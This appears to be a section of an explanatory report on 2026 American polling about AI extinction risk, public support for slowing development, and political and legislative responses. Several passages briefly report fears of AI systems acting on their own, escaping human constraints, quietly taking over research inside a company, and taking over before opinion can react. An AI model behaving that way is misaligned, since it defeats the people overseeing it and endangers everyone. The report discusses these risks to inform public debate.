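Evidence is the hardest thing to check. Repeating a claim adds no evidence, and Fortune and MPR News both relied on the Associated Press. Most of these percentages are individual judgments. Hinton gave the 10% figure more authority by supporting it, but he told the BBC in the same sentence that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Samrat X and Sharma included that caveat in their column for the Indian site Newslaundry, just after attributing Hubinger's 10% to Coxon.

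## Do the public and governments take the warnings seriously?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity and that companies are developing it too fast, but few rank it among the issues they care about most. Politicians are divided. President Trump has dismissed the danger, while some members of Congress and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal have treated it as real. The polls discussed here are nearly all American, so they provide little evidence about opinion elsewhere.

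### Could AI end humanity?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, reports the highest recent figure, with 38% of US adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 US adults that Public First conducted online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15. In that poll, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity someday, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

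Two earlier polls asked whether AI was likely to wipe out humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey for The Argument in which only 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely.

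| Poll | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
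| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, such as a house fire. "Moderate risk" has no agreed meaning, so two people who both accept Hubinger's 10% could disagree about whether it is moderate. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both questions were about what was likely. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining civilization without killing everyone.

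None of the four questions set a deadline, so the 63% in Public First's poll doesn't measure how many Americans agree with Hubinger. Someone who believed in a steady extinction risk of 1% a year would face a total risk of about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, and could call extinction unlikely within a decade but likely "someday". Rethink Priorities, a research group, allowed for this in April 2023 by asking 2,444 US adults separately about the next 10 years and the next 50.

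People also agree that many other things could wipe out humanity. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, 62% said the same of an act of God and 44% of AI. Naming AI in the question may also raise the figure. When YouGov asked in early 2026 whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were. In a later survey that asked specifically about AI, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned, even though the broader question already covered AI.

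### When do people expect it?

Pollsters rarely ask when people expect superintelligence. The nearest substitute is a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, conducted from March 31 to April 2. Respondents compared AI with people who do various tasks professionally, both now and "a decade from now". The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

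| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

These people expected little change. Only 10% thought AI would beat professionals at stand-up comedy within ten years, the lowest figure for any of the 22 tasks. So at most about one in ten Americans could have expected AI to beat professionals at all 22. Even fewer can have expected superintelligence by 2036, because it would have to outdo the best people, not just typical professionals.

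About a fifth of respondents were unsure about most tasks, and the survey came before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Still, the results suggest that many people who fear AI are not thinking of superintelligence in the next few years. Their expectations are much closer to those of LEAP's experts than those of AI company heads.

A survey published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points the same way. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults that autumn. The description of "Superhuman AI" they were given said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents thought the transition would be quick. Although 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI eventually, they thought it would come much later than expert-level AI. A campaign group's description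 might be expected to push people toward short timelines, so their doubts about a quick transition are fairly convincing.

### Should development slow down?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

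Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in Public First's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

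Including arguments in a poll question seems to affect the results less than the choice of answers does. In 2023, YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause on some AI development when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included an argument in favor, and 60% when it included arguments on both sides.

Questions that set caution against speed produce larger majorities but are less informative. Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). It is easy to support "careful" development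 when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. But 86% still supported independent safety standards when Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback, slower development.

### Did the September warnings change minds?

SmarterArticles says the September warnings raised the poll numbers, but it bases this on comparing the 53% in YouGov's 2025 survey with the 63% in Public First's. The two firms asked different questions, and people can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. The difference in wording could explain the entire increase.

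Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the September poll, 53% did. The warnings therefore had no visible effect on this answer, though people could easily become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

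In the longest American survey series on extinction, people say how concerned they are that AI might wipe out the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). AI then improved quickly, but the share fell to 43% that November and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*).

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). The polls are three years apart, so the change can't be credited to one week in September, and liberals may also have turned against AI because of Trump's support for the industry. But Trump's dismissal of the danger hasn't persuaded most of his voters. In Public First's poll, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy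 humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

Warnings may have had a clearer effect in Britain in 2023. YouGov has regularly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, but the share rose by ten points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement (YouGov, 2023). The release and the statement came within months of each other, so the poll can't separate their effects.

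### Fear without urgency

Few people who expect AI to cause extinction treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up about nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. Shortly before the November midterm elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

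SmarterArticles takes this as a sign that people do not hold the belief as a conviction. It notes that Gallup left AI off a list of 16 national worries in March 2026, and that only about 300 people joined a February march in London that its organizers called the largest ever on AI safety. The march is better evidence than the list, because respondents can't choose a worry that a pollster doesn't offer. But both came before September, so neither can show how people reacted to Coxon and Hubinger.

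The same article contrasts people's fear of AI with their use of chatbots, but the two are compatible, since Coxon himself considers today's AI safe to use. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were worried about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

People can also sincerely fear something but give it little attention because they see nothing they can do about it or have more urgent worries, such as paying the rent. Jain thinks opinion could change quickly if the danger stopped being theoretical, and compares AI with abortion. Polls understated how much voters would punish Republicans for the end of *Roe v. Wade* until the Supreme Court overturned it. A quick change is plausible for job losses, which voters would notice while they could still respond. With an AI takeover, the first unmistakable sign might come too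 late for a change in opinion to help.

The public also has mixed views of the people giving the warnings. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought it was marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Someone can think an executive is sincere about the danger and still not trust that executive to handle it. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger Hubinger warns about.

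### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments took up the subject early and then largely dropped it. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The hosts of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 were more interested in investment and adoption than in safety. Vice President Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity, because he expected AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people by 2030 at the latest. Vance had read *AI 2027* by that May, so at least one senior official knew the forecasts in detail, whether or not he believed them.

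In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute appealed to the public with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement notes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but it makes no forecast of its own.

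The institute argued that the public agreed, citing Bryson Gillette's survey, in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That total combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with people who would allow it once developers had confirmed they could control it. The statement matches the second group's view well, but the first group wants something stricter.

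### What Trump and Beijing say

On September 11, 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he worried about human extinction from AI. According to SmarterArticles, he said he did not, but that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things "that won't happen", and he soon called the fear of extinction a hoax.

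These remarks reject the danger without addressing when superintelligence might arrive. His argument about winning also assumes that the winner could control what it built, which Hubinger and Christiano doubt. The public doesn't share Trump's priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent also disapproved of his handling of AI.

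In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the assumption that Chinese leaders would never discuss limits because they see no danger, though it does not commit the government to slowing down, and Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones.

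### Bills that nobody has passed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most drastic response in Congress. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and pause frontier AI development, with penalties modeled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. They announced it on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so his posts can't have prompted it.

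Three other proposals would regulate the most advanced AI without banning it (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
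| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to accepting the forecasters' view, because its power to limit the growth of AI capabilities is useful only if they might grow dangerously fast. Schiff's approval rule would come too late to prevent one danger the forecasters describe, because an AI system could take over research inside a company that never released it. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice this.

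None of these proposals was law in early December, even though Altman and Amodei were by then suggesting limits of their own. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto any that passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January, they would start in the middle of 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research.
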